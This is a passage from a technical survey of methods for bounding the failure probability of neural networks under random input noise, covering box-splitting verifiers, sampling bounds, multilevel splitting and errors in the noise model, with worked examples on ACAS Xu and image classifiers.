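A deep network gets one such function per layer. Let z_k be the output of layer k, with K layers in total. The bound becomes

max( c(z_K) − λ_K(z_K) ) + Σ max( λ_{k+1}(z_{k+1}) − λ_k(z_k) ) + average of λ₁(z₁),

where the sum runs over k from 1 to K − 1. Each maximum concerns a single layer, so a program can handle the layers separately. The λ's play the role of Lagrange multipliers, the numbers that ordinary constrained optimization attaches to its constraints, which explains the name "functional multipliers".

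The bound is exact if λ_k(z) is 1 whenever the remaining layers turn z into a failure and 0 otherwise. But the average of λ₁ is then the failure probability we were trying to find. In practice the functions have to be simple, and the bound gets looser the more they differ from the exact ones. Computing the maxima also requires limits on each layer's values. These limits come from bound propagation and loosen the bound further.

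The two-input network fails when the sum of its two ReLU outputs, z₁ and z₂, exceeds 2. The linear function λ = (z₁ + z₂)/2 is never negative and is above 1 in every failure, so the largest value of c − λ is 0. The average of λ is 0.40, so, again by Markov's inequality, the network is safe with probability at least 0.60. λ² meets the same conditions and has an average of 0.33, which raises the bound to 0.67.

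Berrada and colleagues tested noisy inputs on a small image network trained on handwritten digits. The network should be unsure when it sees anything else, even if noise of up to ±0.04 disturbs each pixel. They scored the proved limits on its confidence by how well those limits separate unfamiliar images from digits, on a scale where random ranking gets 50 percent. Using only the range of the noise gave 5.4 percent, and linear multipliers gave 5.6 percent. Adding an exponential function, which can exploit the independence of the pixel errors, raised the score to 23.2 percent, a large relative gain but still a weak guarantee.

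The proof used a spread parameter of 0.1 for the noise. A value of 0.04 would have given a tighter bound, and it is valid for any error that has mean zero and stays within ±0.04.

### Dividing the input space into boxes

All three methods describe the network's behaviour over the whole region with a few simple functions or a single ellipsoid. For the two-input network, they prove lower bounds between 0.51 and 0.67 on the probability of safety, far below the true value of 0.905. Dividing the input space into boxes gives each box its own bounds.

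The algorithm that Boetius, Leue and Sutter (2025), in *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound*, describe starts with one box that covers all possible inputs. Bound propagation computes limits on the output for the box. If all outputs are safe, the algorithm adds the box's probability to a running total for safe boxes, and if all are unsafe, to a total for unsafe ones. Otherwise it cuts the box in two and puts both halves back on the list. It always continues with the undecided boxes that have the highest probability. At any moment,

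total of safe boxes ≤ safe probability ≤ 1 − total of unsafe boxes.

The boxes do not overlap, so their probabilities can be added. Undecided boxes widen the gap between the limits, but both limits remain correct. If the noise is independent across inputs, a box's probability is the product of the probabilities that each input falls within its interval.

A box may extend to infinity. The algorithm cuts an unbounded input at 0 and then at 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, so the part that remains unbounded soon has almost no probability. In the two-input network, cutting each axis at 0, 1 and 2 gives 16 boxes. Each cell below shows a box's probability and what the bounds on y prove about that box.

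| | x₂ below 0 | x₂ from 0 to 1 | x₂ from 1 to 2 | x₂ above 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ below 0 | 0.250 safe | 0.171 safe | 0.068 safe | 0.011 unsafe |
| x₁ from 0 to 1 | 0.171 safe | 0.117 safe | 0.046 undecided | 0.008 unsafe |
| x₁ from 1 to 2 | 0.068 safe | 0.046 undecided | 0.018 unsafe | 0.003 unsafe |
| x₁ above 2 | 0.011 unsafe | 0.008 unsafe | 0.003 unsafe | 0.001 unsafe |

For example, if x₁ lies between 0 and 1 and x₂ between 1 and 2, y can be anywhere from −1 to 1, so the box stays undecided. The safe boxes have a total probability of 0.844 and the unsafe ones 0.063, so the safe probability lies between 0.844 and 0.937.

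Some of the unsafe boxes touch the line y = 0, which counts as safe, but the points of contact have probability zero, so the bounds are still correct. The algorithm of Boetius and colleagues classifies a box as unsafe only if y is strictly below 0 throughout, so it would keep cutting these boxes. After the same cuts, its upper bound would be 0.993.

Cutting each undecided box into quarters settles half of the quarters and narrows the range to between 0.879 and 0.923. Each further round halves the width of this range and doubles the number of undecided boxes. Narrowing the width to one in a million takes 17 rounds and leaves about 260,000 undecided boxes, which a computer can handle easily.

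The number of undecided boxes grows much faster with more inputs. Halving every side of a box with n inputs produces 2ⁿ smaller boxes, and the safety boundary passes through roughly half of them, which therefore stay undecided. With five inputs, each halving of the gap multiplies the number of undecided boxes by about 16, and 17 halvings multiply it by about 3 × 10²⁰.

The proof takes much less work if noise rarely reaches the boundary. With 10 in place of the 2 in the network, cutting each axis at 0, 1, 2, 4 and 8 gives 36 boxes. These are enough to prove that the failure probability is below 1.5 in a million, because the undecided boxes all lie far from the nominal input. Very rare failures can therefore be bounded with certainty if the network has few inputs and a wide safety margin.

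### Choosing where to cut

For an image with 3,072 inputs, cutting each input's range once gives 2³⁰⁷² boxes. A linear classifier, however, needs only one cut. Independent Gaussian noise of equal variance has the same distribution in every direction, so one can rotate the axes until the first points along the weight vector w. A single cut across that axis at the decision boundary then gives the exact failure probability.

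Rotating the axes also solves correlated noise. The noise can be written as Az, where z is a vector of independent standard Gaussians and AAᵀ = Σ, and multiplication by A becomes an extra linear layer in front of the network. The boxes then divide the space of z, where their probabilities are easy to compute.

In a deep network, splitting the inputs along a single direction is rarely enough to decide which are safe. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses random samples to choose where to split. The program draws points from the undecided box with the highest probability and keeps mainly those whose output lies near the safety limit. It then fits a regression tree to these points, which separates those with different outputs through a sequence of yes-or-no questions about single inputs. Each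 final branch of the tree is a box. CROWN, the bound propagation method on which α-CROWN builds, then tries to prove each box safe or unsafe. The samples affect only the choice of boxes, so the resulting bound still holds with certainty.

ProbStar, a 2023 tool that Li and colleagues compare with theirs, splits the input set where ReLUs switch on or off. Within each piece the network is linear, so the unsafe part has flat sides and the network needs no further approximation. For the two-input network, this gives four pieces, one for each combination of signs, and the exact answer of 0.905, which boxes can only approach.

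But the number of pieces can double with every ReLU, and the tool works only for ReLU networks. The pieces also have slanted sides, and Boetius and colleagues note that finding the probability of such shapes takes a lot of computation. They give this as their reason for splitting along the input axes, although the best tools for worst-case verification split on neurons.

### Why exact probabilities are hard to compute

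No known method computes the exact failure probability quickly for every network. Boetius and colleagues cite a proof by Luca Marzari and others that even the simplest version of the problem, with uniformly distributed inputs, is #P-complete ("sharp-P-complete"). Problems in #P involve counting solutions, while those in the better-known class NP involve deciding whether a solution exists, for instance whether some combination of true and false values makes a logical formula true.

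One can see the connection by building a logical formula out of ReLUs. Let each input be 0 (false) or 1 (true) with equal probability. The expression 1 − a computes "not a", ReLU(a + b − 1) computes "a and b", and 1 − ReLU(1 − a − b) computes "a or b". A network made of these parts returns 1 if the formula is true and 0 if it is false. If we call an output of 1 a failure, then for n inputs

failure probability = (number of solutions) / 2ⁿ.

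A fast method for computing exact failure probabilities could therefore count the solutions of any formula, which computer scientists believe cannot be done in time polynomial in n. Even distinguishing a failure probability of 0 from one of 1/2ⁿ would show whether the formula has a solution.

The proof concerns exact values and the hardest networks. Boetius and colleagues point out that it does not determine which problems are solvable in practice. Random sampling gives an approximate value much more easily and is the usual choice for large networks.

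### Results for aircraft and rocket controllers

ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for crewless aircraft, is a standard test problem. It consists of 45 networks, each with 300 neurons and five inputs that describe the positions and movements of two aircraft. Li and colleagues tested nine of these networks. The requirement, as they state it, is that a network must not give "clear of conflict" as its best advice in certain situations. For network 2-2, they proved in 241 seconds that the probability of safe advice lies between 0.924 and 0.992.

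They also tested networks that land a simulated rocket. These networks have nine inputs and 100 neurons, and must counteract a tilt of 6 to 20 degrees. The table shows the gap between the upper and lower limits for the easiest and hardest of the nine ACAS Xu networks, for network 2-2, and for all four rocket problems.

| Problem | Inputs | Gap, Li and colleagues | Time | Gap, ProbStar | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
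| ACAS Xu 1-6 | 5 | 0.015 | 47 s | 0.063 | 316 s |
| ACAS Xu 2-2 | 5 | 0.068 | 241 s | 0.088 | 430 s |
| ACAS Xu 3-7 | 5 | 0.076 | 386 s | 0.086 | 465 s |
| Rocket 0, right tilt | 9 | 0.652 | 34 s | 0.715 | 141 s |
| Rocket 0, left tilt | 9 | 0.265 | 24 s | 0.832 | 225 s |
| Rocket 1, right tilt | 9 | 0.231 | 19 s | 0.554 | 225 s |
| Rocket 1, left tilt | 9 | 0.079 | 13 s | 0.357 | 117 s |

The running times are not directly comparable, because ProbStar ran on a CPU and the newer method on a GPU. Li and colleagues also chose the settings for the ACAS Xu tests by trying 250 combinations on network 1-6, one of the test cases. Still, their gaps were smaller in every case they report. The gaps for the rocket are large partly because the program stopped subdividing boxes once their probability fell below one in a thousand.

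A gap of 0.65 barely narrows down the failure probability. Even the smallest gap in the table, 0.015, is 15,000 times a target of one failure in a million. The intervals can still prove that a network misses such a target. Network 2-2 is safe with probability at most 0.992, so it fails in at least 0.8 percent of cases. Since both methods give certain bounds, the true value lies in both of their intervals, and ProbStar's upper limit of 0.980 raises the minimum failure probability to 2 percent. Together, the two methods prove that eight of the nine ACAS Xu networks miss the target. The ninth, network 5-3, fails with a probability between 0 and 2.7 percent.

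These numbers should not be read as error rates under sensor noise. Li and colleagues introduce the Gaussian as a fixed input plus noise, but the requirements they test cover wide ranges of flight states. A distribution over such a range describes the situations a controller meets, not the sensor error around one nominal input. The paper's main text does not state the means and covariances used, so it is hard to judge how realistic the distributions are.

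Boetius and colleagues report an ACAS Xu experiment that comes closer to sensor noise. They took 25 randomly chosen inputs to network 1-1 and let two of the five values vary uniformly by up to 5 percent of their range. Bounding the probability of each of the five possible answers took 21 seconds on average. This is a different and smaller task than the one for network 2-2, so the times do not show which method is faster. In a comparison by Li and colleagues, branch and bound ran out of time on all nine networks after two hours. That result does not show which method is faster either, because they used a basic version that always halves the longest side of a box, without the better cutting rules of Boetius and colleagues.

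Another experiment by Boetius and colleagues shows how slowly the bounds converge. They bounded the share of inputs for which three ACAS Xu networks violate a requirement, with all inputs in a given region equally likely. For network 4-3, the share lay between 0.17 and 2.92 percent after ten seconds and between 1.12 and 1.75 percent after an hour. The gap shrank by a factor of 4.4 while the time grew by a factor of 360. This is close to the rate expected for five inputs, where each halving of the gap multiplies the time by 16. Narrowing the gap to one in a million would require more than twelve further halvings. For network 4-9, the gap shrank faster, by a factor of 16 in the same time.

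Running time depends more on the number of inputs than on the size of the network. In a benchmark on income data that tests whether a network treats men and women alike, Boetius and colleagues solved problems with up to seven input variables in less than half an hour, but eight variables took more than an hour. Widening a network with four input variables to 10,000 neurons hardly changed the time. They caution that the larger networks brought no benefit on this task and may not have had more complicated decision boundaries.

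### How a proof can lose its certainty

The theorems behind these methods are valid, but programs often simplify the problem before applying them, most commonly by cutting off the tails of the Gaussian. *PROVEN* limits the standard deviation in each input to a third of the region's half-width, on the grounds that 99.7 percent of the noise then lies inside the region. That percentage is right for one input, but an image of a handwritten digit has 784. If the inputs are independent and at this limit, all 784 stay inside the region in only 12 percent of readings, and with 3,072 inputs this falls to 0.025 percent. The linear bounds do not cover readings outside the region, so the Gaussian results are not certain bounds unless one subtracts the probability of those readings.

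For 3,072 inputs, a box must extend about 6.3 standard deviations in each direction to leave out only one reading in a million. In the running example, that is 0.63 in each direction, more than half the full brightness range. Linear bounds on a deep network would be very loose over such a box. The multiplier method of Berrada and colleagues has the same difficulty because its general theorem requires bounded noise.

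Cutting off the tails also changes the distribution's mean. Berrada and colleagues illustrate their method with a Gaussian variable X that has mean 1 and standard deviation 1 before they restrict it to values between 0 and 1. They derive an upper limit of 0.37 for the average of e^(−X), but the true average is e^(−1/2), or about 0.61. Their calculation uses the mean of the original Gaussian, 1, instead of the mean of the restricted one, 0.54. With the correct mean, the method gives a valid limit of 0.66. The error does not affect the theorem, but the method can return a false bound if it is given the wrong mean.

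Li and colleagues start from a bounded region that contains, for example, more than 99.999 percent of the noise. Their bounds on the failure probability remain correct because the method treats everything outside the region as undecided. But the noise can fall outside this region with a probability of up to ten in a million, so proving a failure probability of at most one in a million would require a larger region.

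Discarding small boxes is harmless for the same reason, as long as their probability still counts toward the gap between the bounds. In the ACAS Xu tests, the program stopped cutting boxes once their probability fell below one in 100,000. A gap of 0.0675 for network 2-2 means at least 6,750 such boxes remained. If a program left them out and rescaled the remaining probabilities to add up to 1, the network would appear safe with a probability of 0.991, although the proof guarantees only 0.924.

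Rounding errors are harder to control. Boetius and colleagues state that a practical tool must account for floating-point errors and that theirs does not yet. For example, a program may compute the lowest output for a box as slightly above zero when the true value is slightly below, and so declare an unsafe box safe. Semidefinite programs have a similar weakness because solvers satisfy the conditions only up to a small tolerance.

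Rounding errors can also build up when the probabilities are added. Graphics processors often use single precision, in which neighbouring numbers just below 1 are about 6 × 10⁻⁸ apart. Rounding a safe probability of Φ(5) to the nearest of these numbers can change the corresponding failure probability, 2.9 in ten million, by up to 10 percent. If the failure probability is below 3 × 10⁻⁸, the safe probability can round to 1, which makes the computed failure probability zero. Adding the probabilities of a million boxes to a total close to 1 could, in the worst case, produce an error of 0.03.

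To keep rounding errors from invalidating the bound, the verifier must round every lower limit down and every upper limit up, and add up small failure probabilities directly instead of subtracting a total from 1. The resulting proof still describes a network that computes with exact real numbers. The network in the device rounds its results, so a complete proof must also bound the difference between the two.

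## Bounding the failure probability from samples

Random sampling avoids most of the difficulties of these proofs. A tester draws noise from the noise model, adds it to the nominal input, runs the network and counts the failures. This works for any network the tester can run. A network with many inputs doesn't need more samples, but it is harder to handle with methods that divide the input space into boxes. Tests run on the device that will use the network also include that device's rounding errors.

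In exchange, the result involves two probabilities. A statistical bound states that the failure probability is at most ε, with confidence 1 − δ. The first number, ε, describes how often the network fails under noise. The second, δ, describes the test: it is the chance that a lucky set of samples lets a network through whose failure probability is above ε. (From here on, δ is this chance and no longer a perturbation.)

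### Tests without a failure

Suppose the true failure probability is p. Then N independent samples all succeed with probability (1 − p)^N. If p is above ε, this is less than (1 − ε)^N. The tester therefore needs (1 − ε)^N ≤ δ, which gives

N ≥ ln(1/δ) / (−ln(1 − ε)).

Showing with 99.9 percent confidence that the failure probability is below one in a million takes about 6.9 million samples with no failures (6.91, the natural logarithm of 1,000, divided by one millionth). For one in a billion, it takes 6.9 billion. At a thousand network runs per second, the first test takes about two hours and the second about 80 days. Raising the confidence from 99.9 to 99.9999 percent only doubles the number of samples.

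The confidence is not the probability that a network that passed the test meets the limit. If a company tested only networks that miss the limit, few would pass, but none of those would meet it. Calculating that probability requires an assumption about how likely each value of p was before the test. *Data-Driven Certification of Neural Networks with Random Input Noise* (Anderson and Sojoudi) discusses an earlier method that assumes all values of p between 0 and 1 are equally likely. After N samples without a failure, the probability that p exceeds ε is (1 − ε)^(N+1), so the required number of samples is practically the same.

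The tester must also choose N before testing and accept the result. A network with a failure probability of exactly one in a million per reading has a 0.1 percent chance of passing, but if its developer can start again after each failed test, the chance of passing within ten attempts is about 1 percent.

Good networks often fail this test too. The linear classifier in the running example has a failure probability of 2.9 in ten million, well below one in a million. Yet 6.9 million samples contain two failures on average, so the classifier passes only 14 percent of the time. With 20 million samples, the tester can allow up to seven failures at the same confidence, and the classifier passes 78 percent of the time.

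Baluta, Chua and colleagues built PROVERO, a tool based on hypothesis tests of this kind, in *Scalable Quantitative Verification For Deep Neural Networks* (2021). The user sets a limit on the failure probability, and PROVERO returns yes or no for whether the network stays within it. They applied it to 38 networks with 3,000 to 50 million hidden units. On one group of networks, they compared it with ERAN, a tool for worst-case proofs, at 11 perturbation sizes. The running times were similar, and PROVERO returned a result at every size, including the larger ones where ERAN was inconclusive.

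This doesn't make PROVERO the better verifier, because the two tools solve different problems. PROVERO's guarantees rest on random samples, so they are statistical bounds in the sense used here, although Baluta and colleagues call them sound. Tit, Furon and Rousset (2021) point out in *Efficient Statistical Assessment of Neural Network Corruption Robustness* that the number of network runs grows in proportion to one over the limit. Very low limits therefore remain infeasible to check.

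### Why an additive error says little about rare failures

A tester can also estimate the failure probability and state a margin of error. Sivaramakrishnan, Pilipovsky and colleagues (2024), in *SAVER*, use the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality for this purpose. With

N ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2m²)

samples, the observed share of failures lies within m of the true probability with confidence 1 − δ. For a margin of ±0.01 and 99.9 percent confidence, this takes 38,005 samples.

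If none of the 38,005 samples fails, the inequality shows only that the failure probability is at most 1 percent. The formula for tests without a failure gives 0.018 percent for the same samples. The inequality gives a weaker bound because its additive margin has to hold for every failure probability, including one half, where the observed share of failures fluctuates most. A margin of one in a million would require 3.8 trillion samples.

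SAVER is a software toolbox that offers this bound and a second one. The user describes a set of acceptable outputs, and the program computes how far each sampled output lies inside or outside it. The second method takes the output that lies farthest out and moves the edge of the set to that point. The enlarged set then contains at least a share 1 − ε of all outputs, with confidence 1 − δ, if

N ≥ (1/ε) × 1.58 × (ln(1/δ) + 1).

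For ε = 0.01 and 99.9 percent confidence, the formula gives 1,251 samples, which is more than necessary. The edge is too far in only if all N samples fall short of the true 99 percent limit, which has probability 0.99^N. The formula for tests without a failure therefore applies, and 688 samples are enough.

| Limit on the failure probability | No failure seen | SAVER, farthest output | Additive error of the same size |
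|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 688 | 1,251 | 38,005 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 6,905 | 12,510 | 3.8 million |
| 1 in a million | 6.9 million | 12.5 million | 3.8 trillion |
| 1 in a billion | 6.9 billion | 12.5 billion | 3.8 × 10¹⁸ |

Sivaramakrishnan and colleagues tried both methods on a simulated Cessna that steers along a runway using a neural network and a wing camera, with Gaussian noise in every pixel. The aircraft starts 5 metres off the centre line and must be within 1 metre of it after 100 metres in at least 90 percent of runs. The aircraft did not meet this requirement. The additive method used 381 simulated runs and widened the limit to 1.9 metres, while the other method used 126 runs and widened it to 2.25 metres.

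The smaller figure is a tighter limit, but its guarantee covers fewer runs. The toolbox picks the limit that 90 percent of the sampled runs respect, and with a margin of error of 10 points, this establishes only that 80 percent of all runs respect it. The 2.25-metre limit holds for 90 percent of all runs, with 99.9 percent confidence.

Another example used noise from a Cauchy distribution, which produces extreme values so often that it has no mean or variance. Chebyshev's inequality requires a variance, so it doesn't apply. Sampling still works, but the result can be very loose. The farthest of 12,510 sampled outputs gave a disc with a radius of about 16,200, while a disc of radius 767 held 99.9 percent of the 3.8 million outputs sampled for the additive method.

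### Scenario optimization

Moving one edge outwards until it covers all the samples is a simple case of scenario optimization, which replaces a requirement on a probability with the same requirement on every sample. Anderson and Sojoudi use it to look for a set of outputs that is safe and contains nearly all the outputs that noise produces. In terms of the safety level defined earlier, which is nonnegative for a safe output, their program is

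maximize (lowest safety level in the set) − λ × (size of the set),

subject to the condition that the set contains all N sampled outputs.

The user chooses a family of sets, and the program finds the best member. If the family is all balls, the program finds the best centre c and radius r. Let the safety level of an output y be a · y + b. Its lowest value in the ball is then a · c + b − r‖a‖. A larger λ gives a smaller set, which describes the outputs more precisely but may be worse for proving safety.

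If the problem is convex (so that it has no misleading local optima) and

N ≥ (2/ε) (ln(1/δ) + k),

where k is the number of adjustable parameters, then the set contains the network's output with probability at least 1 − ε, with confidence 1 − δ. If the lowest safety level in the set is also nonnegative, the failure probability is at most ε. The parameters appear in the formula because a flexible set can fit closely around the samples and miss much of what lies between and beyond them. In a convex problem, at most k samples determine the solution, which limits this effect.

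An example from the paper shows why the smallest set isn't always the best. A network replaces the negative entries of a two-number input with zero. The noisy input is spread evenly over a diamond with corners at (0, 0), (2, 0), (1, 1) and (1, −1), and an output is safe if its second number is at least −0.5. Every output is safe, because the second number is never negative. But the smallest disc containing all the outputs has centre (1, 0) and radius 1, so it extends down to −1 and doesn't prove safety. A disc with centre (1, 0.75) and radius 1.25 also contains all the outputs, and it does prove safety because it extends down only to −0.5. The program with a small λ finds a disc of this kind.

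To compare their method with *PROVEN*, Anderson and Sojoudi used half-spaces as the family of sets. The best half-space ends at the lowest safety level among the samples, so the method reduces to drawing samples and reporting that level. The table shows lower bounds on the safety level, averaged over ten images, for a digit classifier with three hidden layers of 1,024 neurons, under uniform noise in every pixel and with ε = 0.001. The safety level here is the score of the correct class minus that of a randomly picked wrong class.

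| Noise per pixel | *PROVEN* | 25,026 samples |
|---|---|---|
| ±0.01 | 68.87 | 36.86 |
| ±0.05 | −111.09 | 34.32 |
| ±0.1 | −729.24 | 31.10 |
| ±0.5 | −6,872.3 | 6.89 |

A positive number means that the network is safe for at least 99.9 percent of the noise, on average over the images. *PROVEN* shows this only at ±0.01, while sampling shows it even at ±0.5 and takes about two seconds on a laptop. The difference comes mostly from *PROVEN*'s linear bounds, since the two methods gave similar results for linear classifiers.

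The numbers in the first row are inconsistent. If the safety level is at least 68.87 for 99.9 percent of the noise, a small sample should almost never contain a much lower value. Yet in a run with only 101 samples per image, the lowest values averaged 37.12. The experiment picked the wrong classes at random, so the two methods may have used different ones. This is unlikely to explain the very large differences in the lower rows, but the table is not an exact comparison.

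The experiments also show how noise differs from an adversary. For two networks with 20 neurons per layer, an exact solver found that an adversary needs to change each pixel by only about 0.07 to succeed, on average over the ten images. Sampling still gave a positive average bound for noise of ±0.1. Anderson and Sojoudi state that their study "is not intended to assess adversarial robustness" and that certificates like theirs may fail completely when there is an adversary.

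Running a very deep network thousands of times can be slow, so the method also replaces the later layers with linear bounds and samples only the shallower network that remains. For networks with up to 25 layers, this cut the sampling time by a factor of nearly 100 while loosening the bound only slightly. However, the linear bounds make the method partly worst-case again and generally require noise with a hard limit.

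### The size of the error in regression networks

Many networks that process sensor data return a quantity instead of a class, and there the size of the error matters. Levene and Harris (2026), in *Robustness of neural networks to random noise perturbations of their inputs*, define a bound for this case. They add Gaussian noise to all the test inputs and compute the mean squared error, the average squared difference between the network's answers and the true values. Their measure is the smallest number θ (theta) for which

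P( mean squared error under noise ≤ θ ) ≥ 95 percent.

The method estimates θ from repeated random draws, without access to the network's weights. The noise in each input is a chosen multiple of that input's own standard deviation in the data. For classifiers, the method uses the Brier score, which measures the squared difference between the predicted probabilities and the correct answer.

For each of the five data sets tested, the table shows the noise level at which θ reaches twice the error without noise when all numerical inputs are noisy. The last column is the paper's robustness index, where 1 is best.

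| Data | Task | Test cases | Noise that doubles the error | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US cancer deaths by year | regression | 31 | 0.055 | 0.99 |
| Flu vaccination rates | regression | 31 | 0.073 | 0.66 |
| Breast cancer | classification | about 140 | 0.303 | 0.40 |
| Heart disease | classification | about 60 | above 1 | 0.28 |
| Handwritten digits | classification | 1,000 | 0.153 | 0.17 |

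The index ranks the cancer deaths network first, although its error doubles at the lowest noise level of all five. The heart disease network, whose error never doubles within the tested range, comes fourth. The index produces this ranking because it rescales each error curve to run from 0 to 1, which removes the size of the error and leaves only the shape of its growth. The doubling point is a more useful measure for an engineer choosing a network for a noisy sensor.

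The regression results provide little evidence about sensors. The only input of the cancer deaths network is the calendar year, and a noise level of 0.055 means the year is off by about six months. Levene and Harris tested both regression networks on the 31 points used to train them, and describe them as a proof of concept.

An estimate of θ is also not a statistical bound, because it can be too low. The formula for tests without a failure gives such a bound. If a tester draws noise for the whole data set 135 times and reports the largest mean squared error, that number is at least θ with 99.9 percent confidence. This bound covers only the average error over the data set, which can be small even if one input has a very large error.

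### Multilevel splitting

For failure probabilities of one in a billion or less, plain sampling takes too long. *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness* (Webb, Rainforth and colleagues, 2018) instead uses multilevel splitting, a method from the 1950s that reaches a rare event through a series of more common ones.

1. Draw 10,000 noisy readings and compute the network's score for each.
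2. Find the level below which the lowest tenth of the scores lie, and discard all other readings.
3. Copy the remaining readings at random until there are 10,000 again.
4. Change each copy in 1,000 small random moves, and undo any move that takes its score back above the level.
5. Return to step 2 with the new readings, until the level reaches zero, where the network fails. Multiply the shares that survived each round.

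The moves must preserve the noise distribution, apart from the restriction to scores below the level. For Gaussian noise, Tit and colleagues use a simple rule that replaces the noise vector η with

(η + sν) / √(1 + s²),

where ν (nu) is a fresh noise vector and s sets the size of the move. Dividing by the square root keeps the variance the same.

In the running example, the score starts at 0.5 and has a standard deviation of 0.1. A tenth of the readings score below 0.372, and a tenth of those score below 0.267. Repeating this step gives levels of 0.191, 0.128, 0.074 and 0.025. Of the readings below 0.025, 29 percent are below zero. The failure probability is therefore 0.1⁶ × 0.29, or 2.9 in ten million.

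The moves in this example take 60 million network runs. Plain sampling would find about 17 failures in the same number of runs, enough for a rough estimate, so the advantage of splitting is still small. But each time failures become ten times rarer, splitting needs only another 10 million runs, while plain sampling needs ten times as many.

If the network never fails, the level never reaches zero. Webb and colleagues therefore stop once the running product falls below a chosen minimum, and report a failure probability of zero.

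Splitting was tested on 500 requirements for a small network that predicts whether two cars will collide. Exact verification had shown that 172 of them can be violated. Splitting found a violation of each of these, typically in about three seconds. Plain sampling took three minutes to draw 10 billion samples and missed the eight rarest violations. Both methods estimated a failure probability of zero for the other 328 requirements. On a network with two million parameters that sorts images into a hundred classes, splitting agreed with plain sampling wherever failures were common enough to compare.

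In another experiment, they followed a digit classifier through provably robust training against changes of up to ±0.1 per pixel. Failures under ±0.2 noise became rarer, but failures under ±0.3 noise became more common again after about 20 passes through the data. The worst-case method used in training couldn't have revealed this, because it ran out of memory at both noise levels.

### Which guarantees hold for finite samples

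Any violation that splitting finds is real, because the program has run the network on that input. The estimated probability is correct on average if the scores have a continuous distribution and the readings in each round are perfect draws from the noise below the current level, but a finite number of moves produces only approximate draws. In the experiments of Webb and colleagues, too few moves or badly chosen levels made the estimates systematically wrong, and images with more inputs needed more moves. Even an estimate that is correct on average is not an upper bound with a stated confidence.

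Tit and colleagues provide such a bound. Their method, Last Particle, keeps only a few readings, often just two. Each step makes the highest score among them the new level and replaces the reading that had it with a fresh one scoring below that level. Let q be the probability that noise produces a score below the current level. If every replacement is independent of the other readings, each step increases −ln q by a random amount with a known distribution, whose average is one divided by the number of readings.

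This distribution gives the number of steps needed for a given confidence. With two readings, q falls to one in a million after 28 steps on average. If the level has not reached zero after 46 steps, the failure probability is below one in a million with 99.9 percent confidence. A bound of one in a billion with the same confidence takes 64 steps. At 40 moves per replacement, the two bounds take about 1,800 and 2,600 network runs, while plain sampling needs 6.9 million and 6.9 billion.

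However, a test with two readings rejects the linear classifier more than 99 percent of the time, even though that classifier meets the limit of one in a million. More readings make the test more discriminating but slower.

Tit and colleagues correctly describe their guarantees as non-asymptotic in the number of readings, but the guarantees also require replacements to be independent. A replacement starts as a copy of another reading and becomes independent only as the number of moves grows without limit. They prove that the error shrinks exponentially with the number of moves, but they don't show how large it still is after 40 moves. The stated confidence is therefore exact only in the limit, except in simple cases such as a linear classifier with Gaussian noise, where a program can draw independent replacements directly.

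On the ACAS Xu aircraft networks, exact verification found violations in 112 cases, and Last Particle passed nine of these at a limit of 10⁻⁵⁰. Tit and colleagues conclude that the limit was not low enough. But if the five inputs are spread evenly, a failure region with a probability below 10⁻⁵⁰ would have to be about 10⁻¹⁰ of the input range wide in each direction, which is finer than the single-precision numbers these networks usually use. It seems at least as likely that the sampler's moves never reached the region, or that the violations lie exactly on its edge. Ten repetitions gave the same answers, so repeating the test doesn't expose the problem.

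On handwritten digits with noise of up to ±0.1 per pixel, Last Particle passed 85 percent of the images, while ERAN could prove only 22 percent safe against every such change. Each rejected image has a real failure, so the share that is safe in the worst case lies between these two figures. The method also handles large networks. On ResNet50, a standard network for photographs, it passed 81 of 100 images under noise of ±0.02 at a limit of 10⁻¹⁵, with about 1,500 network runs per image. *Gradient-Informed Neural Network Statistical Robustness Estimation* (Tit, Furon and Rousset, 2023) presents a later method that also uses the network's gradients to estimate failure probabilities more efficiently.

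### Failures that sampling misses

The main objection to all these methods is that sampling can miss a small region of failures that an adversary would find. In the running example, a test draws 6.9 million noise vectors. Nearly all have lengths between 5.1 and 5.9, and none has a length near 0.5, which is all the adversary needs. The linear classifier passes this test without a failure one time in seven, even though the adversary succeeds every time.

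More samples would not help, because noise practically never hits the small ball of errors considered earlier, even though it lies only 0.01 from the nominal input. Webb and colleagues acknowledge that their method may miss such regions, and that the distance to the nearest failure may matter more against an effective adversary.

Plain sampling can bound the probability of failure under random noise even when the samples miss small failure regions. The derivation of the sample size makes no assumption about the shape, number or location of these regions, so the bound would cover the combined probability of even a million tiny ones. If no sample produces a failure, then with 99.9 percent confidence the probability that sensor noise causes a failure is at most one in a million per reading, provided that the noise follows the assumed distribution.

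Splitting doesn't have this protection. Suppose an input has a score of 1, ten standard deviations from the boundary, but the network also fails whenever the noise exceeds 4.26 standard deviations in one direction perpendicular to w. This happens once in 100,000 readings, ten times the limit. Suppose too that the score hardly changes until the noise is close to this second failure region. Last Particle, with two readings and 40 moves per replacement, follows the falling score towards the ordinary boundary. Its 1,840 moves have less than a 2 percent chance of entering the second region, so it passes the network about 98 percent of the time, although its stated error rate is 0.1 percent. Plain sampling would find about 69 failures among 6.9 million readings. A tester can guard against this by also running a plain test, which gives a valid bound at the level its sample size supports.

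A plain test also limits how much an attacker can raise the failure probability by acting before the noise arises. If the noise is Gaussian with a standard deviation of 0.1 and 6.9 million samples produce no failure, the network is right with a probability of at least 0.999999, which corresponds to 4.75 standard deviations. By the smoothing argument, an attacker who shifts the nominal input by 0.1 by changing the scene can raise the failure probability to at most Φ(1 − 4.75), or about 0.009 percent. The smoothed classifier built from the same network still classifies the input correctly under every shift shorter than 0.475. Both guarantees hold with the test's 99.9 percent confidence.

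## What happens when the assumed noise distribution is wrong

Neither a proof nor a test on simulated noise can reveal a mistake in the noise model, because the proof assumes the model and the test draws its samples from it. In the running example, the linear classifier fails 2.9 times in ten million readings if the noise is Gaussian with a standard deviation of 0.1 and independent across the 3,072 inputs. A small mistake in one of these assumptions can raise the failure probability by a factor of fifty or of several hundred thousand, depending on which assumption is wrong.

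### A standard deviation that is too low

Suppose the true standard deviation is 0.12, 20 percent above the assumed value. The nominal score of 0.5 is then 4.17 standard deviations from the decision boundary instead of 5, and the failure probability is Φ(−4.17), about 15 in a million, which is 54 times the calculated figure. If the true value is 0.125, which puts the assumed value 20 percent below it, the failure probability is 110 times the calculated figure.

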